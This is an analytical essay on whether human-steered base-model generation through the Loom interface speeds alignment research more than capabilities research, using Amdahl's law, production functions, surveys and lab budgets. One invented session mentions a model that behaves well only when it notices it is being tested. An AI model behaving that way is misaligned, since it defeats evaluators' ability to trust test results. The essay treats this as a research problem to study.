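# Does human-steered text generation help alignment research more than capabilities research?

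## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

In human-steered text generation, a person samples several continuations of a text from a language model, keeps or edits the useful ones and continues from there. A handful of people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI began to work this way in 2020, more to help themselves think than to produce prose. Some alignment researchers hope that such tools will do more for research on making AI safe than for research on making it more capable. Whether that hope is justified depends on how the two kinds of research differ.

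Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Alignment research aims to make them pursue what their developers and users intend. The two overlap, and people draw the line in different places. The forum thread *Alignment and capabilities* notes that if "capabilities" covered everything that makes a system more useful, alignment research would by definition be a small part of capabilities research. The thread's example of overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. Researchers first presented it as alignment work, but it also seems to have made models more capable. Most of the material for the argument comes from the post *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees and janus (2023), for whom the practical question is whether a piece of research shortens the time left to solve alignment.

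Alignment research also divides into empirical and conceptual work. Empirical research tests methods on real models and scores the results. Conceptual research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and theory, with little to test directly. A researcher might ask, for example, what it would mean for a system to accept correction, and whether a proposed definition survives counterexamples. The hope about text generation mostly concerns conceptual research, which Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats as harder to evaluate than empirical research.

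### Steering a base model

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Developers train most models further to act as assistants that answer questions in a steady, cooperative voice. Given the first half of an essay, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Running it twice will usually produce two different second halves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning, in which the prompt stands for text that exists in some possible world and the output is a sample from the model's predictions of what would follow it there.

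Loom is an interface for exploiting that variation. The pseudonymous researcher janus built it after months with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The game let players retry a passage but saved only one version of the story, and *Multiverse Writing* quotes janus on the lack of branching. Loom keeps every continuation in a tree. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version for the note-taking program Obsidian, where one keyboard shortcut creates a set number of branches below the current text, each with a different completion of everything up to the cursor.

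In an invented session, a researcher wants a way to tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it has noticed that it is being tested. She types the opening of an essay, ending mid-sentence with "A third approach, which nobody has tried properly, is to", and asks for five continuations. Two restate familiar proposals, one turns into a conference programme, and one is fluent but, on a second reading, empty. In the fifth, the approach is to make the test look more artificial in small steps and watch for the step at which the behaviour improves. She keeps the fifth, deletes a boastful clause at its end, types "The trouble with this is that" and samples again from there. If none of the new continuations is useful, she can return to the fork and try another one, because Loom keeps every branch.

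In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes the same routine on a larger scale. janus generated fewer than five continuations per fork on average, but sometimes more than 100, and usually reached the next fork within a paragraph. janus steered the text mostly by choosing among continuations, and the typed additions were often only half a sentence or a single word. Selection can give this much control because ten successive choices among five continuations pick out one of 5<sup>10</sup> paths, or nearly ten million, although the model was already fairly likely to write any of them.

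Kees and janus argue for using a base model here because assistants' better behaviour reduces the variety of their output. A company that sells a chatbot needs even its worst answers to be tolerable, but a researcher looking for an idea can keep the best answer in a batch and discard the rest. In a toy model where the quality of continuations follows a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A wider spread therefore raises the expected quality of the best continuation even if the average stays the same. This assumes that the researcher can recognise the best one.

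### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the case for expecting alignment to gain more runs as follows.

1. Capabilities research is compute-bound. Its pace would rise more from extra compute, the processing power available for training models and running experiments, than from extra ideas.
2. Alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, which means that its workers do not yet share a framework, methods or standards of success. It is also ideation-bound: its pace would rise more from better or more numerous ideas than from extra compute or engineering.
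3. Human-steered text generation mainly supplies ideas. It adds no compute and little engineering.
4. Human-steered text generation therefore speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research.

This argument is a reconstruction. *Cyborgism* and *Conditioning Predictive Models* each supply parts of it, but neither contains the whole. In online discussions, defenders of automated alignment research make a similar argument. They say that safety work is currently short of labour more than compute, and that researchers could in principle settle much of it by theory alone. But their argument is much broader, because it covers all kinds of labour, including writing code, and has AI systems doing the work, whereas here a person chooses among continuations in Loom.

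Premise 2 combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. A field without a shared framework may have too few ideas, or it may have many and no agreed way to choose among them. In the second case, generating more ideas would not help researchers choose. Whether alignment lacks ideas is in dispute, and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, looks to structural barriers instead to explain what holds back automated alignment research. Premise 1 can be true even if ideas matter a good deal to capabilities research, because a laboratory short of processors has good reason to want better guesses about which experiments to run. The conclusion requires that capabilities research would gain *less* than alignment research from the same supply of ideas, and premise 1 alone does not establish that.

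### What *Cyborgism* claims

Kees and janus published their post in February 2023, soon after OpenAI released a plan for alignment that relied on automated research assistants, with people mostly providing oversight. They objected that useful assistants would need traits that base models lack, such as goal-directedness and the ability to hold a long train of thought, and that adding those traits is capabilities research. They proposed leaving the base model as it is and having a human set the goals and keep track of the argument while the model contributes a wide range of ideas. They called this pair a "cyborg" and aimed to use it to "differentially accelerate" alignment.

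Kees and janus compare the two fields late in the post, when they discuss dual use, meaning that capabilities researchers could adopt the same tools. They describe capabilities research as much more empirical, with shorter feedback loops, more explicit mathematics and a heavy reliance on trial and error. They find alignment research wordier, more philosophical and often disconnected from reality, though a footnote partly exempts directions such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside.

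Neither premise 1 nor premise 2 appears in this contrast. The passage doesn't mention compute, and it leaves open whether trial and error is slow for lack of processors or for lack of sensible things to try. It also doesn't include the claim that alignment research lacks ideas more than anything else.

Kees and janus agree that alignment "feels pre-paradigmatic", but they don't think capabilities research rests on much understanding either. They think its mathematics often serves to sketch an intuition, and that progress comes from trying many things until something works. A field that gets so far with so little understanding might gain a lot from better thinking, and they warn that capabilities researchers "might also benefit a lot" from it. They call the spread of the tools the "weakest link" in their threat model. By default, they expect anything they develop to have uses in both fields.

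So in *Cyborgism* the tilt towards alignment has to come largely from controlling who has the tools. Kees and janus hope to find methods that only alignment researchers could use, and they list the study of how the two fields differ as a later project. In the meantime they propose soft barriers: no public demonstrations, and no tools that work out of the box. They concede that these barriers will probably work best for tools that do little. If the barriers looked too weak, developers would have to close the source code and restrict access, and if the risk grew too great, they would have to abandon the research direction.

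Loom's history is mixed on this point. A comment under the post describes the newer versions as proprietary or not publicly accessible. But the Obsidian plugin is a reimplementation that its developers designed to be easier to use than the original, which is roughly what a soft barrier would rule out.

Human-steered generation could also advance capabilities research even if no capabilities researcher ever opens Loom. Each session records which branches a skilled person kept and which she dropped. Kees and janus expect a constant temptation to collect these records and train a system to do the steering itself, which would save time and allow the work to grow. Doing so would turn a tool for alignment researchers into ordinary capabilities research.

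### Who asserts the premises

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* states premise 1 most plainly, in a comparison of two imagined futures. In one, AI can contribute to many areas of AI research by 2030. Researchers solve key problems in alignment theory that year, while capabilities research benefits little because its progress depends mostly on massive increases in compute. This scenario is a short version of the four-step argument, except that the tool is capable AI in general rather than human-steered text generation, and the scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast.

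The other future starts from a premise much like premise 2 but reaches the opposite conclusion. In this scenario, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research sees no large speed-up until 2032, because it is waiting for new conceptual insights and has fewer clear signals of whether an idea works. A shortage of ideas therefore favours alignment only if the tools can supply the particular ideas it lacks. If they can't, the shortage holds alignment back while the field that needs code and experiments moves ahead. The argument therefore depends on premise 3 much more than that premise's modest wording suggests.

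Premise 3 has less support than the others. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus reports using GPT-3 mainly for open-ended exploration and hardly at all for routine tasks, though the model was too weak to be of much direct help with alignment. This describes only one person's habits. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an early predictive model that imitates a single researcher on a run of unusually good days, and suggest it might be good for "brainstorming directions, designing experiments, critiquing arguments, and coding". Brainstorming fits premise 3, but coding does not, and capabilities researchers need plenty of it. They also do not compare how much the two fields would gain. Their worry about other users is that once one team has a powerful predictive model, rivals will soon have one too and will prompt it less carefully.

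In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024) worried that language models were already helping capabilities research more than alignment research. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the faults until the program worked. Asking for help with technical alignment research felt very different to him. He was describing ordinary back-and-forth use of 2024 models, so a defender of the four-step argument could fairly reply that branching through a base model is a different activity. But that reply limits the claim to one technique and leaves open whether language models as a whole favour alignment.

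*Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning* directly disputes Premise 1. It is moderately enthusiastic about tools that help alignment researchers work faster, but negative about them if they are equally available to both fields, because concepts matter in machine learning as well as scale. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, and someone may yet think of a better one. If one such idea advances the field as much as years of adding processors, a brainstorming aid could substantially help capabilities researchers.

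### Differential acceleration

The argument's conclusion is about differential acceleration, which means speeding up one field more than another. Speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research can still leave alignment too late. Suppose that alignment needs 20 more years of work at the present pace, and that dangerously capable systems are 10 years away. If new tools speed up alignment research by a factor of 1.5 and capabilities research by 1.2, alignment takes 13.3 years and the dangerous systems take 8.3. Alignment then comes five years too late instead of ten. For it to be ready in time, its speed-up would have to be at least 2 times that of capabilities research, and here it is only 1.25 times.

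Even the factor of 1.5 may be too high. One commenter under *Cyborgism* argued that the human would remain the slow part of any such system, and said they would be very surprised if it sped up research by even 50 per cent.

Some efforts to reduce the risk depend on calendar time, and the tools leave less of it. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions advocacy for a pause in AI development and technology for verifying how others use their compute. With the same numbers as before, a nine-year effort of this kind would finish with a year to spare without the tools but eight months late with them, even though the tools favour alignment throughout.

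Some alignment research is also hard to speed up. *A note about differential technological development* rejects the argument that two units of alignment progress are worth one unit of capabilities progress. It distinguishes parallel labour, which many people can do at once, from serial labour, in which each step has to wait for the one before. On this account, the trade gains some parallel labour but loses time for serial labour, which is what alignment is short of. It is not obvious how this objection applies to Loom. Loom offers more options at every step, which is a parallel gain, but one person still has to read the branches and pick. It would save serial time only if a good continuation brought that person to the next step sooner than they would have reached it alone.

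People close to the cyborgism project were wary of such trades. Staff at the AI company Conjecture had helped develop the idea, and Connor Leahy, who then ran the company, coined the word. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published in the same month as the post, argues that speeding up public progress towards human-level AI is obviously bad to anyone who takes the danger seriously. It allows exceptions, but only with much stronger evidence than people usually require.

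More recent proposals apply differential acceleration to the models themselves. Their supporters want AI systems that are better at the kinds of reasoning alignment needs, rather than a better interface for researchers. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* quotes one such project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, whose members believe that conceptual research is more useful for many safety applications than for capabilities research. The post then disputes all such proposals. It argues that poor judgement, weak reasoning about messy concepts and unreliability where no answer key exists hold current systems back in AI research, and that much the same faults make them bad at alignment research. Its cautionary example is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a harmless-looking way to get more careful answers from a model and helped lead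 to the reasoning models that pushed the whole field forward.

The post acknowledges that skill at philosophy is probably quite useful for alignment and less likely to help automate AI research, but it questions whether anyone can improve that skill without improving other skills too.

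## When does faster idea generation speed up a whole field?

The four-step argument gives two fields the same supply of ideas and predicts that one of them will speed up more. Testing that prediction takes a rule for how faster ideas turn into faster research, and a simple one comes from computing. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that the time a program spends on one of its parts limits how much a faster version of that part can help. For research, Amdahl's law becomes

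speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of a project's time that goes into coming up with ideas, and s is how many times faster the ideas arrive. The formula is simple bookkeeping. A project that used to take one unit of time still needs 1 − f for everything else, the ideas now need f/s, and dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up.

### Ideas as a share of project time

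Suppose a capabilities project and an alignment project each take 100 days, and generating ideas takes 10 of those days in capabilities and 50 in alignment. These shares are invented only to make the two fields differ. If a tool doubles the speed of idea generation, the capabilities project takes 95 days and the alignment project takes 75, so capabilities research speeds up by a factor of 1.05 and alignment research by 1.33. If ideas came instantly, the projects would take 90 and 50 days, for factors of 1.11 and 2.

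This is the strongest form of the argument. With these shares, even a perfect source of ideas could make capabilities research only 11 per cent faster, and a tool that produced ideas 25 per cent faster would speed up alignment research by the same amount. Alignment could therefore gain more even if the tool were a good deal better at machine learning ideas than at alignment ideas. In general, the field that gains more is the one where the tool saves a larger fraction of each project's time. That fraction is f × (1 − 1/s), where f is the share of time spent generating ideas and s is the factor by which the tool speeds up that work.

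Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the same law to science in general. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project's time, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. The later steps, which were already slow, then hold the project up.

f should count only the time when a project is held up for lack of an idea. If a training run lasts two weeks and a researcher works out her next experiment while it runs, having the idea sooner doesn't bring the next run forward. A laboratory with long queues for processors may therefore have a smaller f than one would estimate from its researchers' diaries, which helps the argument. But f may also be too high on the alignment side, because the 50 days include reading the continuations and thinking them over, which Loom doesn't speed up. If that takes 30 of the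 50 days, f is 0.2, and generating text twice as fast gives a factor of 1.11, compared with 1.33 in the simpler calculation.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, but a team that spends less on one task can usually spend more on the others. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) accounts for this shift in spending in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He models research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, under a fixed budget. In one of his examples, a third of the budget goes to machines, roughly the non-labour share in American and OECD figures, and slow tasks limit overall progress as strongly as in Amdahl's law. If the machines became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, and moving the money no longer needed for machines to the remaining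 tasks gives a further factor of 1.5.

The same formula works for ideas instead of machines. If ideas take 10 per cent of the budget in one field and 50 per cent in the other (both figures are invented), a free and unlimited supply of ideas speeds up the fields by factors of 1.23 and 4 respectively. Moving money around widens the difference between the fields, as long as the money can buy whatever the project is short of.

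Jones reaches a conclusion about whole fields that resembles the four-step argument. He thinks extremely capable AI could multiply progress where nearly all the tasks are thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design, but might bring only modest gains where experiments are a large share, as in drug development or particle physics. Conceptual alignment research looks like the first kind of field. Capabilities research is harder to place because it is partly software design and partly expensive experiments. Jones is also considering AI that does most of the thinking, whereas a tool that suggests the next paragraph of an essay does much less.

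### What scarce compute does to the gain

Amdahl's law contains no compute, and premise 1 is about compute. Economists usually describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aK<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>

Here Y is the pace of research, K is compute and L is research labour, which includes having ideas. With units chosen so that all three equal 1 today, the weight a is the share of the work that depends on compute. The exponent r describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and the corresponding elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). At r = 1, either input can replace the other completely. When r is below zero, a shortage of one input limits what more of the other can do, and this limit tightens as r falls.

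With compute fixed at 1 and r at −1, the function reduces to Amdahl's law, 1/(a + (1 − a)/L), where 1 − a is the share and L is the speed.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the function to examine how fast AI software could improve if AI systems supplied unlimited research labour while the stock of compute stayed the same. When r is negative, L<sup>r</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed a<sup>1/r</sup>. With a at 0.5, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace if r is −0.2, and twice if r is −1. The table adds smaller increases in labour and a case with a much more negative r. All its inputs are illustrative, with a at 0.5 throughout.

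| r | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 20% more labour | Pace with twice the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 2 |
| −10 | 0.09 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The ceiling falls by a factor of 16 from the first row to the second, but 20 per cent more labour speeds up research by about 9 per cent in both. Scarce compute limits how much a very large increase in labour can speed up research, but it does little to weaken the effect of a small one. A small increase loses much of its effect only when compute and labour can hardly replace each other, roughly as in the third row.

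This is because the effect of a small gain depends almost entirely on labour's share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the elasticity of an output as the percentage by which it changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. This is different from the elasticity of substitution. In the production function, the elasticity of today's pace with respect to labour is 1 − a, whatever the value of r. Jones finds the same pattern in his model, where the first small improvement in an input raises output in proportion to that input's share of spending.

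"Compute-bound" can therefore mean either that labour has only a small share in the work or that it has a large share but can't replace compute. If a is 0.9, 20 per cent more labour adds only about 2 per cent to the pace whether r is −0.2 or −1, so a modest tool would speed up capabilities research very little. But the usual case for premise 1, that machine learning is empirical and nobody knows what works until they have run the experiment, is mostly a reason to think r is low. A low r matters a great deal to Forethought's question, but much less for a tool that makes researchers somewhat more productive.

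The 20 per cent in the table applies to all research labour. Brainstorming is only one part of that, so making it 20 per cent faster speeds up the field by less. Suppose generating ideas takes half of researchers' working time and becomes 20 per cent faster. By Amdahl's law, labour as a whole becomes about 9 per cent more productive, and with r at −1 and a at 0.5 the field speeds up by about 4 per cent.

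Forethought distrusts the function at the extremes. Economists have typically estimated r in places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and predicting the effect of millions of AI researchers means extending the curve by several orders of magnitude. A 20 per cent change is well inside the observed range, so the formula is more reliable for Loom than for an intelligence explosion. But Cunningham and colleagues call the main attempt to estimate r inside an AI laboratory inconclusive.

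Repeated small gains in labour add less and less, though, if compute does not grow. Suppose labour has already grown tenfold while compute has stood still. With r at −1 and a at 0.5, a further 20 per cent increase in labour adds only about 1.5 per cent to the pace, because compute is now nearly the only constraint. With r at −0.2, it would still add about 7 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call a growth spurt, when AI improves only one of two components that an algorithm needs. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls as the other component comes to account for most of the cost.

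As r approaches minus infinity, the scarcer input alone determines the pace of research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes a limit of this kind, in which the amount of research done depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw research inputs or the means of dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. A lone researcher using Loom can face the same limit on a smaller scale. If she can read only 40 continuations a day and already gets 40, generating another 40 won't speed up her research.

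Compute is also not quite as fixed as the formula implies. Forethought points out that laboratories need compute only to run experiments. If an idea makes the algorithms twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. So some ideas in capabilities research loosen the limit that was supposed to make ideas unimportant there. These ideas may also let empirical alignment researchers run more experiments, but conceptual alignment work, such as a better definition of what it means for a system to accept correction, doesn't usually reduce the compute an experiment needs.

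### More ideas and better ideas

The reasoning so far assumes that the tool only helps people get the same ideas sooner. A tool can also help people get better ideas, and then the share of time they spend on ideas no longer matters.

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 50 experiments a year, and one idea in ten works. It gets five successes. If 12 ideas in 100 worked instead, it would get six, a 20 per cent increase in output. This gain doesn't depend on how much of their time the researchers spend on ideas. With the earlier invented shares, an infinitely fast supply of ordinary ideas could speed up capabilities research by only 11 per cent, so a modest improvement in quality helps this field more than any improvement in speed. If compute fixes the number of experiments outright, faster idea generation doesn't increase the laboratory's output at all.

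Forecasters at the AI Futures Project build this distinction into their *AI Futures Model* (2025), which separates the automation of coding, which makes experiments faster to set up and run, from research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth the resources. In the model, better taste increases the value of each experiment. Improvements in coding matter less and less as a project runs short of compute for its experiments, but taste can keep adding value. If software progress ever becomes self-reinforcing without extra hardware, the forecasters expect better taste to be the main cause. They acknowledge that many of the model's parameters are guesses, but the reasoning about taste assumes only that experiments are scarce.

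Forethought makes a related complaint that the economists' estimates of r come from adding more workers, so they don't measure the effect of cleverer ones. It cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence for a specific number, and the best researchers are probably better at many things besides having ideas. Still, the respondents would have been unlikely to guess six if they believed that compute left little room for better thinking to speed up progress.

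In the forum thread *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one commenter accepts that excellent choices of experiments can partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but argues that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process. The current success rate also limits the gain from better choices. If one idea in ten works now, perfect choices would multiply the number of successes by at most ten. This calculation leaves out what people learn from failures and counts all successes as equally valuable.

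Human-steered text generation can supply better ideas as well as more of them, because the person keeps only the best continuations. Suppose a team can run only ten experiments. With ten candidate ideas, one of which would work, it tests them all and gets one success. With a hundred candidates, ten of which would work, it gets ten successes if it can recognise the good ones, but still only about one if it chooses at random. The value of the extra ideas therefore depends on how well people can judge ideas before testing them, which may differ between alignment and capabilities research.

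Better ideas help alignment too. Conceptual research is usually limited by the months someone needs to work an idea out, so researchers get more done if they spend those months on good ideas more often. Suppose the tool gives alignment research its factor of 1.33 from speed, and gives compute-bound capabilities research nothing from speed but a factor of 1.2 from better ideas. Alignment still gains more, and if its ideas also became 20 per cent more successful, its total factor would be 1.6. The improvement in ideas therefore doesn't overturn the argument by itself. But it does remove the main reason for thinking that capabilities research must gain very little, and the comparison then depends on whose ideas improve more.

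### Relative gains and finishing first

In the earlier example, alignment gained more from the tool but had twice as much work left, and it still finished too late. When the race is closer, the outcome depends heavily on the ratio between the two fields' speed-ups. Suppose that at the present pace alignment needs 10 more years and dangerous capabilities need 9 (both figures are invented). Without the tool, alignment finishes a year late. If the tool speeds up alignment by a factor of 1.33 and capabilities by 1.05, alignment takes 7.5 years and capabilities take 8.55, so alignment finishes about a year early. If both fields speed up by 1.33, capabilities take only 6.75 years and alignment finishes nine months late.

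Alignment receives the same help in both cases, so an alignment researcher could not tell which case she was in from her own speed-up alone. As before, the ratio of the two speed-ups determines whether the order of finishing changes, but the threshold is now 10/9, or about 1.11, instead of 2. Speed-ups of 1.33 and 1.05 give a ratio of 1.27, which exceeds the threshold. Equal speed-ups give a ratio of 1, so they can never change the order.

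Better ideas in capabilities research can erase alignment's lead. If they speed up capabilities research by a factor of 1.2, while faster idea generation speeds up alignment research by its factor of 1.33, both finish in 7.5 years. Step 4 of the argument still holds, since alignment has gained more, but alignment has no lead. If alignment ideas also improved by 20 per cent, alignment would need only 6.25 years and would be well ahead again.

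These calculations assume that each speed-up stays constant. Jones warns that a burst of AI ability often raises the pace more at first than later, because in many fields each advance makes the next one harder to find. That need not change which field finishes first, because an estimate of ten years' work can already include the harder stretches. A fall in f is a bigger problem for the argument. Alignment research is supposed to spend so much of its time on ideas because it is pre-paradigmatic. If it succeeds, its researchers should come to share a framework, and more of their work will then consist of carrying out plans whose outline everyone accepts. Suppose that happens halfway, and f falls from 0.5 to 0.1 for the last five of the ten years' work. The first half then takes 3.75 years and the second 4.75, for a total of 8.5. Capabilities research, with its speed-up of 1.05, still takes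 8.55 years, so alignment's lead shrinks from more than a year to less than three weeks.

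## Is machine learning research limited by compute, engineering or ideas?

The calculations so far used invented shares. Real ones are hard to find because no laboratory publishes how much of a project goes into having ideas. The available evidence is researchers' reports about their own work, a few companies' budgets and some attempts to trace past progress to its causes.

### What researchers report

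The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. CSET compiled contact details for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2 per cent of the names on the lists. Two-thirds of the people who finished the survey worked in universities and 29 per cent in industry.

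Respondents picked the project from the past five years that they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of compute and 51 per cent for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Forty-three per cent had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years, although 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

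These answers count against premise 1, but they are weaker evidence about ideas than they seem. "Talent" covers both the engineer who stops a training run from crashing and the person who thought of the experiment, so the 52 per cent who would hire first could have had either in mind. The survey question closest to the issue of ideas was about what drives progress in the field as a whole. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, and 31 per cent strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the coming decade, the figures were 40 per cent for compute and 53 per cent for algorithms, but this was a forecast by people who mostly did not work at the largest laboratories.

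But the more processor time respondents had used on their most demanding project, the more they worried about having enough compute in future, and the more often they had changed their plans for lack of it. Academics who had used the most worried most. According to CSET's own report on the survey, *The Main Resource is the Human*, heavy users also more often made compute their first budget priority. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was constraining progress towards more general models, and say this affected only a small minority of researchers. But worries about dangerous capabilities mostly concern that minority, because it includes the people who build the largest models.

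The survey may also understate how much compute matters to everyone else, because people choose projects that fit their equipment. One respondent would have loved more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher will rarely reject a project for lack of compute, because they don't consider projects that need more than they have.

Software now does some of the work that respondents wanted to hire people for in 2022. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and reports that these companies increasingly treat making AI better at programming and AI research as a top priority. They would have less reason to do so if processors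 were the only limit on research, though they also earn money from selling coding tools.

Interviews come closer than the survey to separating ideas from engineering. David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses. Owen could not estimate how long this took, because it overlapped with reading and designing experiments, but by the researchers' descriptions it was quick compared with carrying the ideas out. All eight described coding and debugging as important and slow, and they remained a core part of senior researchers' jobs. One researcher had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a method that saves computation by having a model compare fewer pairs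 of words.

If these eight are typical, ideas take up a small share of project time in capabilities research. The four-step argument depends on this, but engineers' time explains the small share at least as much as compute does. The difference hardly matters for human-steered text generation, which supplies neither processors nor much working code, but it matters a great deal for language models in general because they write code well. Owen's interviewees expected AI to speed up their field mainly through engineering over the following five years.

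The interviews give much less support to the idea that better hypotheses would help little. In summarizing them, Owen describes hypotheses and engineering as similarly important. A team's work for three months can depend on a hypothesis that someone thought of in an afternoon.

### What OpenAI's budget shows

Budgets show what a laboratory thinks is worth paying for. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3 billion on compute for training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users, according to press reports used by Epoch AI. It also booked $1 billion for research compute, but that figure spreads the cost over several years, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI paid about $2 billion during the year. Salaries came to about $700 million. The compute figures come from investor documents and include projections for the last quarter.

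Most of the $3 billion that OpenAI spent on training seems to have gone on work other than producing its released models. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI adds the two together, which gives $5 billion of compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6 per cent of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

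Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which published their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai. These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure spending rather than computation. Experiments waste more processor time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat lower than their share of the spending.

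These figures show that most compute goes into finding out what works. This fits premise 1, since laboratories are willing to pay billions for experiments, but it also means that bad ideas are expensive. If OpenAI had spent all of its remaining $4.5 billion on testing ideas, a 20 per cent higher success rate would have been worth another $900 million of compute, more than the company spent on salaries. The true figure is lower, because not all of the $4.5 billion was spent on testing ideas, but a laboratory with that budget has a strong reason to want better ideas.

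In the production function from the previous section, the effect of a small increase in labour depends mainly on labour's share of the work. If a laboratory can buy as much compute and hire as many people as it wants at market prices, and it spends its money well, that share should equal labour's share of the budget. The table compares OpenAI's $700 million of salaries with the three possible figures for compute. The last column uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

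| Compute that counts | Amount in 2024 | Labour's share | Pace with 20% more labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, as booked | $1 billion | 41% | 1.07 |
| Research compute, as probably paid | $2 billion | 26% | 1.05 |
| All research and development compute | $5 billion | 12% | 1.02 |

So 20 per cent more labour speeds up research by either 7 per cent or 2 per cent, depending mostly on an accounting choice. The salary figure is also imprecise, because it leaves out equity and includes people who do no research. But in every row, a 1 per cent increase in compute speeds up research more than a 1 per cent increase in labour, and in this sense OpenAI was compute-bound in 2024.

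The spending share alone still doesn't identify a bottleneck. A laboratory that spends well moves money between compute and people until an extra dollar buys the same progress on either. If compute is 75 per cent of the budget, 1 per cent more compute speeds up progress three times as much as 1 per cent more labour but also costs three times as much, so neither input is scarcer per dollar.

The reasoning also fails if one of the inputs is rationed. When a company can't buy all the processors it wants at the going price, compute matters more than its share of the budget suggests, and the same is true of labour when the company can't hire enough people of the quality it wants. Some ideas don't appear in the budget at all, because laboratories read them for free in other people's papers.

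OpenAI's spending has also grown sharply since 2024. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for research and development compute in 2025. For 2026, it reports commitments of about $50 billion for all compute, including serving customers, which is roughly three times the 2025 total for all compute. The 2024 shares may therefore be a poor guide to today's.

### Can labour replace compute?

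We can judge how easily a laboratory could use people in place of processors from how its spending responds to price changes, but not from a single year's budget. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If the laboratory can easily substitute compute for researchers, it will buy far more compute per researcher, and compute will take a larger share of its spending. If it needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, it will buy hardly any more compute per researcher, and compute's share will fall.

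Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year, for which they estimate the average wage, the price of computation, the number of employees and the compute used for research. They then measure how compute per employee changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages.

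In their simplest model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, so a laboratory would use about six times as much compute per employee if the relative price of compute halved. An elasticity that high would make compute and labour good substitutes, and a laboratory short of processors could make up for much of the shortage with more thinking, for instance by designing its experiments more carefully.

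In their other model, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw compute, because experiments have to grow with the largest models to be informative about them. They divide research compute by the compute used for training, which gives the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

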